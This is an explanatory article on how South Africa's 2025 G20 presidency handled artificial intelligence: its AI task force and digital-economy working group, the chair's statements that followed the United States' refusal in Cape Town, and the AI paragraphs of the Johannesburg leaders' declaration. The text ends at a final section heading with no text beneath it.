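# Artificial intelligence at the G20 under South Africa's 2025 presidency

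## What South Africa wanted the G20 to do about AI

South Africa was the first African country to chair the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its term ran from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025 under the theme "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability". The government set up a separate task force for artificial intelligence (AI), a subject earlier chairs had mostly left to digital economy officials. It argued that AI should serve development, above all in Africa. The United States blocked a joint ministerial declaration in September 2025 and stayed away from the leaders' summit in Johannesburg that November. How far this set back the agenda depends on what South Africa had asked for and on what a G20 text can do.

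### How the G20 works

Finance ministers and central bank governors started the G20 in 1999, after financial crises in Mexico, Asia and Russia. Heads of state and government began meeting in 2008. The members produce about 85% of the world's GDP. The G20 has no secretariat, head office or charter, and it makes no binding decisions, according to *What is the G20?* (2025), a factsheet from the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank.

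A different member holds the G20 presidency each year. That member sets the agenda, drafts the texts and hosts the summit, working with its predecessor and successor in a "troika", which in 2025 was Brazil, South Africa and the United States. The troika does little to constrain the agenda, so a country can put nearly any topic on it for a year and the next country can drop it. *South Africa's G20 Presidency*, a yearbook chapter from the government's communication service (GCIS), reports South Africa's survey of members about the G20's first full cycle of presidencies. A majority complained of poor continuity from year to year, but many still wanted each presidency to keep the right to set its own agenda.

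G20 officials work on two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks run one, and the leaders' envoys, known as "Sherpas", run the other. In 2025 the Sherpa track had fifteen working groups, including the Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG). A presidency can also add task forces on issues it considers pressing, and South Africa set up three, on inclusive growth, food security and AI.

The G20 agrees texts by consensus, and a text's name shows whether the chair secured it. The ministers of all members have agreed to a ministerial declaration, so it tends to begin with words like "We, the G20 Ministers". When some members refuse, the presidency can still publish a chair's statement on its own authority. One meeting in Japan in 2019 produced both. The ministers agreed a joint text that covered AI, but the hosts published a chairs' statement on the trade tensions of the time. That statement,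 reprinted in Ibaraki Prefecture's *G20 茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合* (2020), offers "the Chairs' assessment of the broadly shared views" of the ministers and reports what "many Ministers" felt, rather than what all of them agreed. A leaders' declaration is issued at the annual summit in the name of the heads of state and government. It carries the most political weight of the three but has no more legal force than the others.

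At the Rio summit in 2024, President Cyril Ramaphosa raised the idea of "sufficient consensus" for cases when full consensus cannot be reached. The term comes from the CODESA negotiations over the end of apartheid, which could move forward without every party's agreement. SAnews' *SA to advocate for transformative policies during G20 presidency* reports that a minister recalled the idea while promising proposals to strengthen consensus-building.

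G20 members had been agreeing statements on AI for five years before South Africa's presidency. In 2019 the G20 (2019) supported five non-binding AI Principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries: inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. In New Delhi in 2023 the G20 leaders promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, and responsible AI in the service of the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations targets for 2030. Brazil's presidency then put more emphasis on development. At Maceió in September 2024 the digital ministers of the G20 (2024) warned that AI could widen digital divides within and between countries, and called for capacity building, joint research and voluntary technology transfer. Two months later in Rio the G20 leaders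 wrote that they looked forward to discussions in a "High-Level Initiative/Task-Force on Artificial Intelligence and Innovation" under South Africa's presidency. Joe Biden's administration agreed to that text, and so consented to the task force.

### Two channels

The first channel was the DEWG, which South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies chaired. The presidency set out the group's year in an issue note, G20 South Africa's *Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG)*. It had four priorities: internet connectivity; digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments; innovation among small firms; and "Equitable, inclusive and just" AI. Under the fourth, South Africa promised five things:

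- a workshop on AI and inequality;
- a toolkit for reducing inequalities connected to the use of AI;
- guidelines on access to data for small firms and researchers, which would also promote data sharing with and by the public and private sectors;
- a workshop on generative AI, the falling cost of good deepfakes and the effect on information integrity, with possible recommendations;
- a set of key elements for national AI strategies, policies and regulatory frameworks, drawing on international experience.

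All five are modest, since officials could finish them without any government changing a law. Outside organisations, which the G20 calls knowledge partners, did much of the work. In June 2025 South Africa (2025) told the council of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, that it was preparing the toolkit with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. It also reported a paper on the data guidelines by the University of Pretoria and Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank on digital policy. Research ICT Africa also ran a workshop on deepfakes. Its *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda* lists TikTok's policy department and Pansy Tlakula of South Africa's Information Regulator among those present.

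The second, more ambitious channel was the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development (the AI Task Force). Data governance means the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, share, use and profit from data. The Rio leaders had not put it in the title. In the concept note for the year, G20 South Africa (2025) proposed that the Task Force work across both the Sherpa and finance tracks and bring together other groups' work on AI in areas such as employment, education, trade and agriculture. Mondli Gungubele, the deputy minister of communications, called it the "nerve centre" for AI across every working group in *3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*, and gave the example of a hackathon that the tourism group had proposed. He wanted the same language on AI in all G20 texts, and said the aim was to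 guide other groups without taking control of them. There was work to coordinate, but the G20 by then had more than twenty working groups, and members were reporting in South Africa's own survey that discussions overlapped and paperwork was growing, so some may well have seen a coordinating body as one more meeting to attend.

The concept note had four planned results for the Task Force. "AI for Africa" was to speed up the African Union's AI strategy by filling gaps in skills, employment, computing infrastructure and policy, with voluntary and in-kind support from G20 members and companies. A Technology Policy Assistance Facility (TPAF) would help G20 members and the wider global South write strategies, policies and laws. The presidency would also hold two high-level workshops. One was a dialogue on data governance, meant to find where the views of officials and civil society converged; the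 other would show ethical uses of AI for development and lead to a report on best practices. (By the time Jedrie Harmse, in *G20 Task Force Three*, described the programme for a South African farming magazine, there were three workshops, the extra one about how AI could support African science.)

The last result was to be a high-level statement committing the G20 to developing and disseminating AI that is "ethical, sustainable, accessible, resource-efficient and environmentally friendly". The drafters called it a statement in one sentence and a declaration in the next, though the two terms differ greatly in meaning at the G20. The text that appeared in September 2025 was a chair's statement, G20's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development* (2025). The other three results needed much less from the membership, because a presidency can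 hold a workshop or start a voluntary programme with whoever is willing.

### AI as a development question

South Africa's case for the agenda starts with data. AI models learn from examples, and the presidency wrote in the DEWG note that the data sets used to train algorithms leave out the vast majority of Africans. It inferred a "strong link between data inequality and the inequality of AI outcomes". In *Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group and Task Force*, communications minister Solly Malatsi said that the world has more than 7,000 languages, but most models learn from a tiny fraction of them, chiefly English and a handful of others. A public service that runs on such a model will work badly for people who speak none of these. Many people are not online at all and so leave little data behind. The concept note gives their number as 2.9 billion, about a third of humanity,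 although this ITU figure dates from 2021 and was already old when South Africa used it.

The presidency argued that even where people in the global South have internet access, their countries risk becoming "a site of data extraction", supplying data and cheap, unskilled digital labour and then importing the finished products. Elsewhere in the concept note, South Africa made a similar complaint about minerals, saying that the countries and communities that have them should gain most from them. Gungubele repeated the common phrase that data is the "new oil".

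These two steps conflict slightly. If models contain too little about Africa, one remedy is for companies to collect more African data, which is what the second step warns about. This is presumably why the Task Force's name includes data governance as well as AI. The concept note calls for a move away from an "individualistic, exploitative model of data ownership" towards community control and a fair distribution of the value that data creates. If people gain some say over their data and some return from it, they can be better represented in AI models without giving the data away. The note sets out principles for this but gives very little detail on how to put them into practice, and it doesn't specify who "the community" would be for, say, a language with speakers in four countries.

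Besides data, the concept note lists unequal access to digital infrastructure, a small pool of AI talent, weak research institutions, gaps in regulation, and market concentration. On market concentration, Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025), written after the ministerial meetings, is blunter, attributing the development of AI to "a handful of corporations in only two countries". Computing power is the clearest example of these problems. Gungubele told delegates in April 2025 that South Africa would have 3,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, by June, through a partnership with the businessman Strive Masiyiwa and the American chipmaker Nvidia. He called this a foundation for Africa's "digital sovereignty", but its reliance on a foreign supplier's chips shows how far the continent had to go.

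If this is right, market forces will not close the gap soon. Rules about safe and fair AI will not close it either, since a country can have excellent rules and no computers. South Africa therefore stressed skills, data sets, infrastructure and help with policy. The weakest part of the plan is its funding. South Africa asked for voluntary contributions from the governments and companies that gain most from the present arrangement, and the concept note gives them no strong reason to pay beyond the appeal to solidarity.

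Research ICT Africa, which had helped with the work as a knowledge partner, credited South Africa with widening a "narrow G20 AI focus" on privacy and security. The earlier texts were broader than that. Inclusive growth was the first of the 2019 principles, and the Maceió ministers titled their AI chapter "Artificial intelligence for inclusive sustainable development and inequality reduction". Malatsi himself said that South Africa was echoing Brazil. The presidency did add attention to the whole chain of production: the labour of miners, data labellers and content moderators, the energy and water that data centres use, and the market power of a few firms. These additions are also the most likely to irritate the countries where those firms are based.

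### The theme and the African Union's strategy

At the second Task Force meeting, in Gqeberha, Gungubele's speech *G20 Task Force on AI, Data, Governance, and Innovation for Sustainable Development* applied the three words of the presidency's theme to AI. Solidarity meant that everyone involved in developing the technology shares responsibility for governing it, that countries cooperate across borders, and that benefits and risks fall fairly, with particular care for marginalised communities. Equality meant AI that is fair and useful to people whatever their race, gender, nationality or income. Sustainability covered future generations and harm to society and the environment. The first two overlap so much that it is hard to think of a policy that would satisfy one and fail the other, but the third adds AI's environmental harm. Gungubele congratulated four leading AI powers, the United States,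 China, Britain and India, on their progress and called them "case studies for us to follow".

The practical content came more from the African Union (AU). Its Executive Council endorsed the AU's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024, a few months before South Africa took the chair. The OECD's online policy database entry for the strategy, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), lists a five-year implementation period, 2025 to 2030, and five areas of action: maximising benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment, and cooperation. South Africa built AI for Africa around this strategy, and told the ITU that a conference of the same name would raise resources for the strategy and for the AU's Data Policy Framework. This was a sensible choice because African governments had already agreed on the plan, the AU had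 held its own G20 seat since 2023, and an AU programme would not end with South Africa's presidency.

### What the agenda stressed less

South Africa's planning documents barely mention the catastrophes that most worry some people who work on AI, such as humans losing control of a very capable system or someone using one to build a biological weapon. The risks in the concept note are privacy breaches, algorithmic bias, unrepresentative data, harmful content, misinformation and disinformation, hate speech, racial and gender violence, and growing inequality. The DEWG note's examples of "more powerful applications of AI" are generative AI and synthetic content, and it proposes human oversight and technical standards for detecting deepfakes. Malatsi mentioned AI safety once in Gqeberha, in a clause about sharing best practices. The ITU paper comes closest to a wider warning when it refers to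 the "increasing dangers posed by AI", but it does not specify them. None of the planned deliverables concerned testing the most advanced models or setting limits on them.

The omission was not new, since G20 leaders at New Delhi and Rio had spoken of safety only in general terms. It also fits South Africa's argument, because a government that expects its people to be left out of AI will worry first about exclusion. But a country that imports its AI systems is also exposed to their failures and has less say over how their makers test them, which was a reason to include safety in a development agenda.

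In June 2025 South Africa told the ITU that G20 members had responded positively to its proposals. Research ICT Africa, which was in the meetings, gave a less positive account as the final rounds of drafting approached. The early sessions had been spent presenting and discussing recommendations. When delegates began trying to agree on wording, "pressure points" appeared, the hardest being the regulation of advanced technologies.

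## The Cape Town ministerial meetings and the American objection

Officials tried to settle these differences at the fourth and last DEWG meeting of the year, held at the Cape Town International Convention Centre from 22 to 25 September 2025. Delegates were to go through South Africa's draft ministerial declaration paragraph by paragraph so that ministers could adopt a finished text on 29 September. Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* gives the fullest account of the talks. The think tank had contributed to the draft as a knowledge partner, so it saw the talks from inside but also had an interest in defending its own wording.

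The United States did not attend in person. In an online statement at the outset, it said that it disagreed with substantial portions of the text and saw little value in negotiating it line by line. It recommended that South Africa issue the text as a chair's statement instead. This made some sense, because a government that objects to much of a text gains little by negotiating single words, and a chair's statement lets the others publish what they like without the objector's name on it. But the American position also meant that the other delegations began four days of drafting knowing that the result might never become a declaration.

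They negotiated anyway, and each country tried to insert wording that suited its own priorities. Some also pushed broader political positions that shifted the tone of the text. Not all of them succeeded, and Research ICT Africa called the result "rather lumpy". It compared the text to a camel, which an old joke describes as a horse designed by a committee, but added that camels do very well in deserts. By the end of the meeting, everyone present had accepted the text. That comes close to the "sufficient consensus" that Ramaphosa had raised in Rio, but a ministerial declaration still needed every member's agreement.

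At the ministers' meeting on 29 September, the American representative rejected the agreed text, and South Africa issued it as a chair's statement, as the United States had recommended a week earlier.

The official accounts do not mention the dispute. In his speech that day, *Opening address G20 Digital Economy Working Group*, Malatsi spoke of "the frameworks and initiatives we have agreed upon" and said that multilateral cooperation had proved "not only possible, but powerful". If this really was the opening address, he may have spoken before the refusal, though the American position was already known. Japan's economy ministry (METI) reported in *G20 Digital Economy Ministers' Meeting and AI Task Force Ministers' Meeting Held* (2025) that the outcomes took the form of chair's statements, but gave no reason. In its later response to the outcome, Research ICT Africa wrote that "key G20 Member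 States", in the plural, had not supported the agenda, but it named none of them, and its account of the September talks has only one country refusing.

G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), the published text, still shows signs of its conversion from a declaration. Most sentences begin "The meeting recognised" or "The meeting reaffirmed" instead of "We recognise" or "We reaffirm", but several uses of "we" remain. The list of annexes still contains a drafting query from the European Union about a "Mismatch of Annexes from para 39". South Africa seems to have taken the text that delegates accepted on 25 September and changed little beyond the grammar. If so, any weakness in the wording predates the American refusal.

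### The Task Force meeting on 30 September

Ministers and officials met the next day for the AI Task Force, and this meeting also ended in a chair's statement, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025). It is unclear whether the United States objected there too, because the statement does not explain why it took that form and Research ICT Africa's description of the veto covers only the DEWG.

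South Africa appears to have settled the form before the meeting finished. Prepared remarks to the meeting by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, already referred to "the Chair's Statement". The text also cites the previous day's DEWG chair's statement as an annex. The presidency may have decided not to seek agreement on a second declaration on Tuesday after failing to secure one on Monday, but that is a guess.

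The Task Force text may have softened late in the process. According to T20 South Africa's *Outcomes Statement* (2025), a meeting of think tanks and trade unions on 27 September quoted the Task Force as placing "digital inequality and data injustice" "at the heart of" the uneven development of AI. Three days later the South Centre (2025) praised the chair's statement for recognising the need for "equal participation of all nations" and for a passage on inequalities that "perpetuate invisibility and discrimination". The published statement has "meaningful participation" instead, and the other two phrases are missing. Both organisations may have been quoting older drafts, and the think tanks and unions perhaps a different Task Force paper, so it is unclear when the wording changed or which country wanted the changes.

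### What the two statements say about AI

Both statements support AI governance that is "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly". A risk-based approach puts heavier requirements on uses that could do more harm. The wording looks like a compromise, since governments that want strict rules and those that want hardly any can both find support in it. Both texts also mention the 2019 AI Principles and two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI.

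The G20 digital economy statement covers data in more detail. It encourages governments to adopt frameworks for "unlocking data for AI" and suggests data pools that small firms and AI start-ups could draw on. It asks companies that hold data to make some of it available for public purposes such as disaster response. It also endorses "data free flow with trust", the G20's term for letting data cross borders while protecting privacy and security. That principle conflicts somewhat with South Africa's fear of becoming a site of data extraction, because a foreign company collecting African data would want it to flow freely.

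An annex to the G20 Task Force statement partly answers this worry. According to the annex, the data governance discussions encouraged technology companies to contribute to national AI development, "including where they extract data value", and data governance is "key to consent and compensation for rights holders". The annex does not specify an amount for the contribution or a way to collect it.

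The Task Force statement describes high-quality data sets in indigenous and local languages as "essential". It sets conditions for access to them, including fair remuneration and respect for traditional knowledge and local ownership. The DEWG statement encourages the development of local-language models. It also encourages open-source models, which developers can adapt instead of building their own from scratch. It supports cooperation on computing facilities but does not specify who would provide them.

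The DEWG text devotes a surprising amount of space to deepfakes. It lists their use in nonconsensual explicit material, fraud, identity theft and the manipulation of public opinion, and notes that the harm tends to fall on children, women, the elderly and others in vulnerable situations. The remedies it discusses are better detection, digital literacy, and watermarks and labels on synthetic content, but none is an obligation. Members "considered" efforts on detection and reflected on steps that AI applications and social media platforms "can take". The Task Force repeated the passage nearly word for word but changed "the G20 members participated" in the deepfakes workshop to "some G20 members participated".

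The Task Force statement also supports the use of AI in public services, so long as governments respect human rights and promote transparency, fairness and accountability. It notes that civil servants need digital skills as well as knowledge of their own field. It also affirms each jurisdiction's right to make its own rules for AI, within international law.

The ministers' texts went beyond the plans for the year in one respect. The DEWG statement includes a commitment to address algorithmic bias and to foster "evaluation frameworks and auditing mechanisms" that would help assess how AI systems perform in real use throughout their life. The passage covers AI systems in general and includes nothing specific to the most capable models.

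### The annexes

Most of the practical content is in the annexes. The DEWG statement has seven, two of them on AI. One is UNESCO's toolkit for reducing AI-related inequalities. South Africa had told the ITU in June that the toolkit addresses inequalities caused by faulty design or unrepresentative training data. The other is the guidelines on access to data. The Task Force added a paper on data governance priorities by the African Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and Research ICT Africa. The DEWG had also promised a set of key elements for national AI strategies and regulation, but no annex has that title.

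The data guidelines give a fair idea of what these documents ask of a government. Suppose a university team wants to train a speech model in isiXhosa. The recordings it needs might sit with a public broadcaster and a telephone company, neither of which has a clear legal basis for handing them over or anyone whose job it is to answer the request. Research ICT Africa's *Guidelines for access to data for researchers* lists the areas in which the guidelines call for action:

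- reforming laws and regulations;
- making institutions ready to handle data access;
- promoting data sharing by public bodies and companies;
- setting technical standards;
- improving data literacy.

In this example, the government would first give the broadcaster legal authority to share the recordings, with safeguards for the people recorded, and then make sure the broadcaster had the staff and file formats to do so. Getting the telephone company to share would be harder, because the DEWG statement only encourages private firms to do so. A companion pilot in South Africa is working on access to African-language data sets.

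UNESCO also gave the Task Force a data governance toolkit. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Working Group on Data Governance Launches Data Governance Toolkit*, it includes legal guidance, self-assessment tools, and advice on privacy and cross-border data flows. The toolkit was a UNESCO project that extended beyond the G20. CADE's *New data governance toolkit launched to support inclusive and ethical digital transformation* lists a Singaporean government agency and the mobile operators' association GSMA among the contributors, and mentions a G20 version planned for the presidency. The toolkit would probably have existed without South Africa's presidency, but this is less clear for the data guidelines.

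### What dropped out

At the start of the year the presidency had set out what it meant by "equitable, inclusive and just" AI in its issue note, G20's *Digital Economy Working Group*. By September the heading was "Equitable, Inclusive, Trustworthy and Sustainable" AI "for Good and for All". Several of the more demanding ideas in the planning documents had disappeared or come out softer:

| Planning documents | Chair's statements |
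|---|---|
| Data justice | Absent |
| Human rights impact assessments | Absent, though both texts refer often to human rights |
| Algorithmic transparency, with a "right to know" | A commitment to "foster transparency" |
| Independent journalism as a key to information integrity | "the important role of the media" |
| Market concentration in AI | Absent |

Data justice was the most political of these. The issue note's passage on digital public infrastructure defines it as redressing both the harms from data-driven technology and the uneven distribution of opportunities, for instance in procurement and research, so it also covers who gets contracts. The statements still refer often to inclusion, but that can mean only that more people use a product someone else owns.

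A human rights impact assessment examines whose rights a product or policy could harm, ideally before anyone is exposed to it. The issue note tied these assessments to the UN's guiding principles for business. The nearest replacement in the final text is auditing tools, which assess how well a system performs. The text doesn't require any company to use them.

Market concentration was not in the DEWG's issue note, though South Africa had listed it as a barrier for developing countries in the Task Force's concept note, which Timcke (2024) reproduces in *G20 Task Force 3*. It appears in neither statement. The DEWG text does call for a "level playing field" in access to data, but a start-up with enough data may still have to rent computing power from one of a few large firms.

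Much of the replacement wording was familiar. "Trustworthy" AI goes back to the 2019 principles, and "for good and for all" to the Indian and Brazilian presidencies. "Sustainable" was an addition to the DEWG's agenda. The AI section of the issue note had not mentioned the environment, but the final text encourages efforts to reduce AI's environmental impact.

### Who weakened the text

Research ICT Africa's longer account of the talks reports that the original draft contained "progressive language" on marginalised communities, human rights and the representation of the global South, and that much of it "was diluted during negotiations". The negotiators favoured "pragmatic conservatism" and wording from earlier presidencies. The United States was not in the room, so other governments must have made or accepted the changes. Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025)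 could lead readers to blame the United States, because it moves straight from the American rejection to the observation that the chair's text avoids formalising rights-centred AI governance and data justice.

The United States may still have influenced the wording. Delegates knew from the first morning what it thought of the draft, and some may have softened the text in the hope of winning its signature later. Research ICT Africa doesn't say which country asked for which deletion, and South Africa may itself have dropped some terms between the issue note and the September draft. Still, if the United States had agreed on 29 September, the declaration would presumably have had the same content, without the term "data justice".

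Because of the American refusal, the text has only the status of a chair's statement. G20 declarations are not binding, so Research ICT Africa overstated the loss when it described it as "a binding commitment for the G20 as a whole". The loss is more likely to matter in later negotiations, because G20 drafters reuse old language, as they did in Cape Town, and a delegation can more easily reject a sentence from a chair's statement than one its own minister agreed to. The refusal affected the toolkits and guidelines less, since they were always voluntary and governments can still use them.

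South Africa had accepted weaker wording for the sake of consensus and then didn't get consensus. In principle a presidency can put what it likes in its own statement, including phrases that others have struck out, but Research ICT Africa writes that there was "no opportunity to reintroduce these provisions". Perhaps South Africa valued the backing of the members who had accepted the compromise. A text reporting what "the meeting" reaffirmed could also hardly include things the meeting had rejected.

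Research ICT Africa is more reliable on the order of events than on the merits of the result. Its chronology fits the published texts, and it admits that countries other than the United States weakened the draft, which a partisan of the presidency might have left out. But it judges the result as a disappointed co-author, because the negotiators diluted ideas it had spent the year arguing for. Alison Gillwald, who led its G20 work, also co-chaired the think tanks' task force on digital transformation. Its *Reflections from the Think20 Task Force on Digital Transformation* credits that group with promoting equity and rights-based data governance. Research ICT Africa acknowledges support from bodies of two G20 members, Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre. It calls itself the only knowledge partner from Africa, although the chair's statement also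 thanks the University of Pretoria.

### The American case and the South Centre's

Research ICT Africa's summary of the American statement gives the objection but not the reasons for it. The closest guide to those reasons is a statement G20 ministers agreed the following year in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, under the United States presidency. It may not match the American reasoning in 2025, because it came later and other members also agreed to it. The ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" while still taking part in international discussions. They warned that outdated or inflexible regulation can unintentionally restrict innovation, and wanted any new rules limited to problems that existing law can't handle. They also wrote that consumers would decide which AI models best met their needs "through free market competition".

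The American objection is respectable, but it works better against a treaty than against the Cape Town text. That text made technology transfer voluntary, and its companion statement affirmed each jurisdiction's right to regulate. The case for the objection is that countries differ in their laws and needs, and international rules agreed while a technology is changing fast may suit nobody a few years later. Poorer countries could also lose a good deal if caution delays useful AI in hospitals and schools, and the Chapel Hill ministers devoted a chapter to AI in public services.

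The Chapel Hill text omits algorithmic bias, deepfakes and digital divides. It mentions "fundamental freedoms" but never human rights. South Africa had asked the G20 to treat unequal access to AI as a shared problem, but the later text mostly leaves AI policy to each country, with some voluntary cooperation.

The South Centre took nearly the opposite view. It welcomed the Task Force statement as reflecting the priorities of developing countries in the G20, and commended it for treating data governance as an imperative. It wanted the United Nations to keep a central role in governing AI. Like Research ICT Africa, the South Centre had an interest in the outcome, since it is thanked in the DEWG statement as a knowledge partner. It also praised the clause on each country's right to regulate, which on its face is close to the sovereignty that the ministers defended in Chapel Hill. But the South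 Centre saw that right as a way for governments to make AI fair, transparent and accountable throughout its life cycle, so a country could fully support the clause and still want far more regulation than the United States did. The South Centre added that the Task Force's work echoed a statement on AI governance by the leaders of BRICS, the bloc that includes China and Russia, a similarity that is unlikely to have appealed to the United States.

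## The Johannesburg declaration, adopted without the United States

The American quarrel with South Africa's presidency began months before Cape Town and had little to do with AI. In February 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, skipped a meeting of G20 foreign ministers. DW quoted him as complaining that South Africa was "expropriating private property" and using the G20 to promote "solidarity, equality, and sustainability", the presidency's theme. In September President Donald Trump said Vice President JD Vance would attend the leaders' summit in his place. On 7 November Trump announced that no American official would go.

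Trump said the boycott was over the treatment of white farmers. He called it "a total disgrace" that South Africa was hosting the G20, as Sasipornkarn reported in *Trump* (2025), and said officials would stay away as long as "these human rights abuses continue". South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) replied the next day in *South Africa notes President Trump's regrettable Truth Social post* (2025). It called the description of Afrikaners as an exclusively white group "ahistorical" and said the facts did not support the claim of persecution. Reuters also described the allegations as widely discredited. After the summit, Trump again gave them as the reason for the boycott in *Statement by US President Donald Trump on Truth Social* (2025).

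The US embassy raised a different objection in a diplomatic note on 15 November, writing that South Africa's priorities "run counter to U.S. policy views" and that the United States could not support consensus on "any documents negotiated under your Presidency". AFP's *South Africa rejects US opposition to G20 summit declaration* (2025) reports that the embassy would accept only a chair's statement reflecting the "absence of consensus". American officials had asked for something similar in Cape Town, but the United States now also refused to join the preparatory talks. Chrispin Phiri, the South African foreign ministry's spokesman, called the demand "coercion by absentia" and replied that a country that stays away loses its say over the conclusions.

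One diplomat told Daily Maverick (2025) that the document's form mattered less than whether it captured the year's agreements. John Kirton, who directs the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, disagreed, telling the newspaper that a chair's statement "would be a major retreat".

### How the leaders adopted it

The leaders' envoys, the Sherpas, began negotiating on Sunday 16 November and finished at 8.30 on Friday morning, after working through the night. According to *G20 sherpas reach agreement on a Leaders' Declaration ahead of Johannesburg Summit* (Fabricius, 2025), Argentina opposed references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, while Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to support for renewable energy. Fabricius mentions no dispute over AI, so the AI paragraphs may have been among the easier ones to agree on.

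Argentina then pulled out just before the envoys were to adopt the draft. Its foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, told the summit that Argentina could not endorse the declaration and objected to how it dealt with the Middle East conflict. The document mentions that conflict once, in a sentence about working for peace in several places. Reuters' *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott, opposition* (2025) notes that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is a close ally of Trump, so the Middle East may not have been the only reason.

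Ramaphosa went ahead anyway, and had leaders adopt the declaration at the start of the summit on 22 November rather than at the end, as is usual. His spokesman, Vincent Magwenya, said that the text "can't be renegotiated" and that South Africa had "what we call sufficient consensus", the idea Ramaphosa had raised in Rio a year earlier.

Accounts differ on how complete the agreement was. In *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite U.S. boycott and opposition*, CBS News reports Magwenya's statement that the other members adopted the text unanimously. Kirton (2025), in *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, likewise attributes a "consensus declaration" to the 20 members other than the United States. Both accounts conflict with what Quirno said. If Argentina's refusal counts, 19 of the 21 members supported the text.

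The declaration opens with "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg", which Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues (2026), in *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World*, explain was a way around the American boycott. They write for the Institute for Economic Justice, which sat in on some of the negotiations as an official partner of South Africa's Sherpa team. They therefore know the talks well but also have some reason to call the declaration a "massive diplomatic success", though they are hard on much of its content.

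A senior American official called South Africa's departure from consensus "shameful", and White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that South Africa had "weaponized" its presidency. The Americans had a point about procedure. If the chair can count only the members who stay and consent, a future chair could use the same method against South Africa. But the embassy wanted a member to be able to boycott the talks and still decide what the others could call the result. No forum that works by consensus could function for long on those terms. (The United States, as the next chair, went further and did not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit, Daily Maverick reported.)

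### The four paragraphs on AI

The declaration has a section on AI, paragraphs 44 to 47 of 122, and a sentence in the finance chapter that supports using AI in the financial sector while limiting its risks. In paragraph 44, G20 leaders welcomed the work of the AI Task Force and commended South Africa's leadership in "advancing global discussions on AI" (G20, 2025).

The second paragraph is the longest and the least original. The leaders reaffirmed the 2019 AI Principles and recalled what they had said about AI in New Delhi and Rio. They listed twelve matters that "must be addressed" if AI is to be safe, secure and trustworthy, including human rights, safety, bias, privacy and human oversight. This is the firmest language in the section, but it doesn't specify who must address them. The list follows the 2023 New Delhi declaration almost item for item, with data governance added at the end.

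In New Delhi in 2023, the leaders promised further discussions on international governance for AI. In Johannesburg they made a vaguer promise of "further discussions to unlock the full potential of AI". They also recognised the need to include "the voices of developed and developing countries", although the inclusion of developed countries had not been in dispute. The Task Force had asked in September for the meaningful participation of developing countries.

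Ramburuth and colleagues read this paragraph more generously. They welcome the inclusion of both groups of countries and the recognition of a UN role in AI cooperation, because the biggest producers of AI, chiefly China, the United States and the European Union, now dominate its governance. But they think the leaders weakened the point about the UN by adding "alongside other relevant existing fora". They also found that the leaders had dropped wording from Rio on bridging the digital divide and on the meaningful inclusion of workers. The loss of the wording on the digital divide is surprising, because the presidency's whole case started from unequal access.

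The last two paragraphs cover the programmes South Africa hoped to leave behind, the Technology Policy Assistance Facility (TPAF) and the AI for Africa Initiative. Much of the wording comes from the Task Force's September text, G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), which makes the edits easy to see:

| Subject | Task Force, September | Leaders, November |
|---|---|---|
| Access to computing power in Africa | "We will promote" it | "We encourage the promotion of" it |
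| TPAF | "welcomed" its establishment | "note" its establishment |
| AI for Africa | "acknowledged" it | "welcome the launch" of it |
| African sovereign AI capabilities | "We encourage" their development | Same sentence, word for word |

In September the sentence on computing power was worded as a promise. By November the leaders only encouraged its promotion, without naming who should do it. The most likely explanation is that the September wording committed no government, since it appeared in a chair's statement that none had to sign, and that leaders wanted a softer verb once they had to put their names to it. The "we" in the September text was probably left over from an earlier draft.

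AI for Africa gained support and TPAF lost some, because "welcome" expresses approval in diplomatic texts, while "note" does little more than record that a thing exists. The leaders also changed the description of TPAF. The Task Force had written that TPAF could help countries shape AI policies that "respect human rights" and serve the public interest, but the leaders wrote that it would draw on "global experiences and research". This may be only tidying, since human rights remain in the list of safeguards, but it leaves TPAF with a more technical purpose.

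The most ambitious idea to remain in the declaration is sovereign AI capabilities, meaning computing power, data, skills and models that a country or region controls itself. It probably remained because it requires so little of anyone. The leaders encourage Africa to develop these capabilities with the help of "voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources" and long-term partnerships. Relying on other people's donations is in some tension with sovereignty, though the declaration also favours investment that creates lasting value on the continent.

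### What the leaders left out

The leaders' AI section omits most of what the Task Force had discussed in September, including deepfakes, AI in public services, and open science and shared research. It also omits the Task Force's affirmation of each jurisdiction's right to regulate AI, although this was one of the few passages the United States might have liked.

The most serious losses for South Africa's own argument concern data. The declaration omits the Task Force's passage on local-language data sets, including its conditions on pay and ownership, and calls only for "high quality and representative datasets". It also omits the Task Force's appeal for contributions from technology companies. Data governance appears in the section's heading, in the Task Force's name and as the last item in the list of safeguards, but the leaders did not explain what they wanted done about it.

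Some of this was unavoidable, because a leaders' declaration also has to cover debt, food, minerals and wars, and four paragraphs have no room for all of a seven-page statement. The leaders also welcomed the Task Force's work, which gives later negotiators a way to cite the longer text but doesn't commit any government to a particular sentence in it.

### Did the boycott help?

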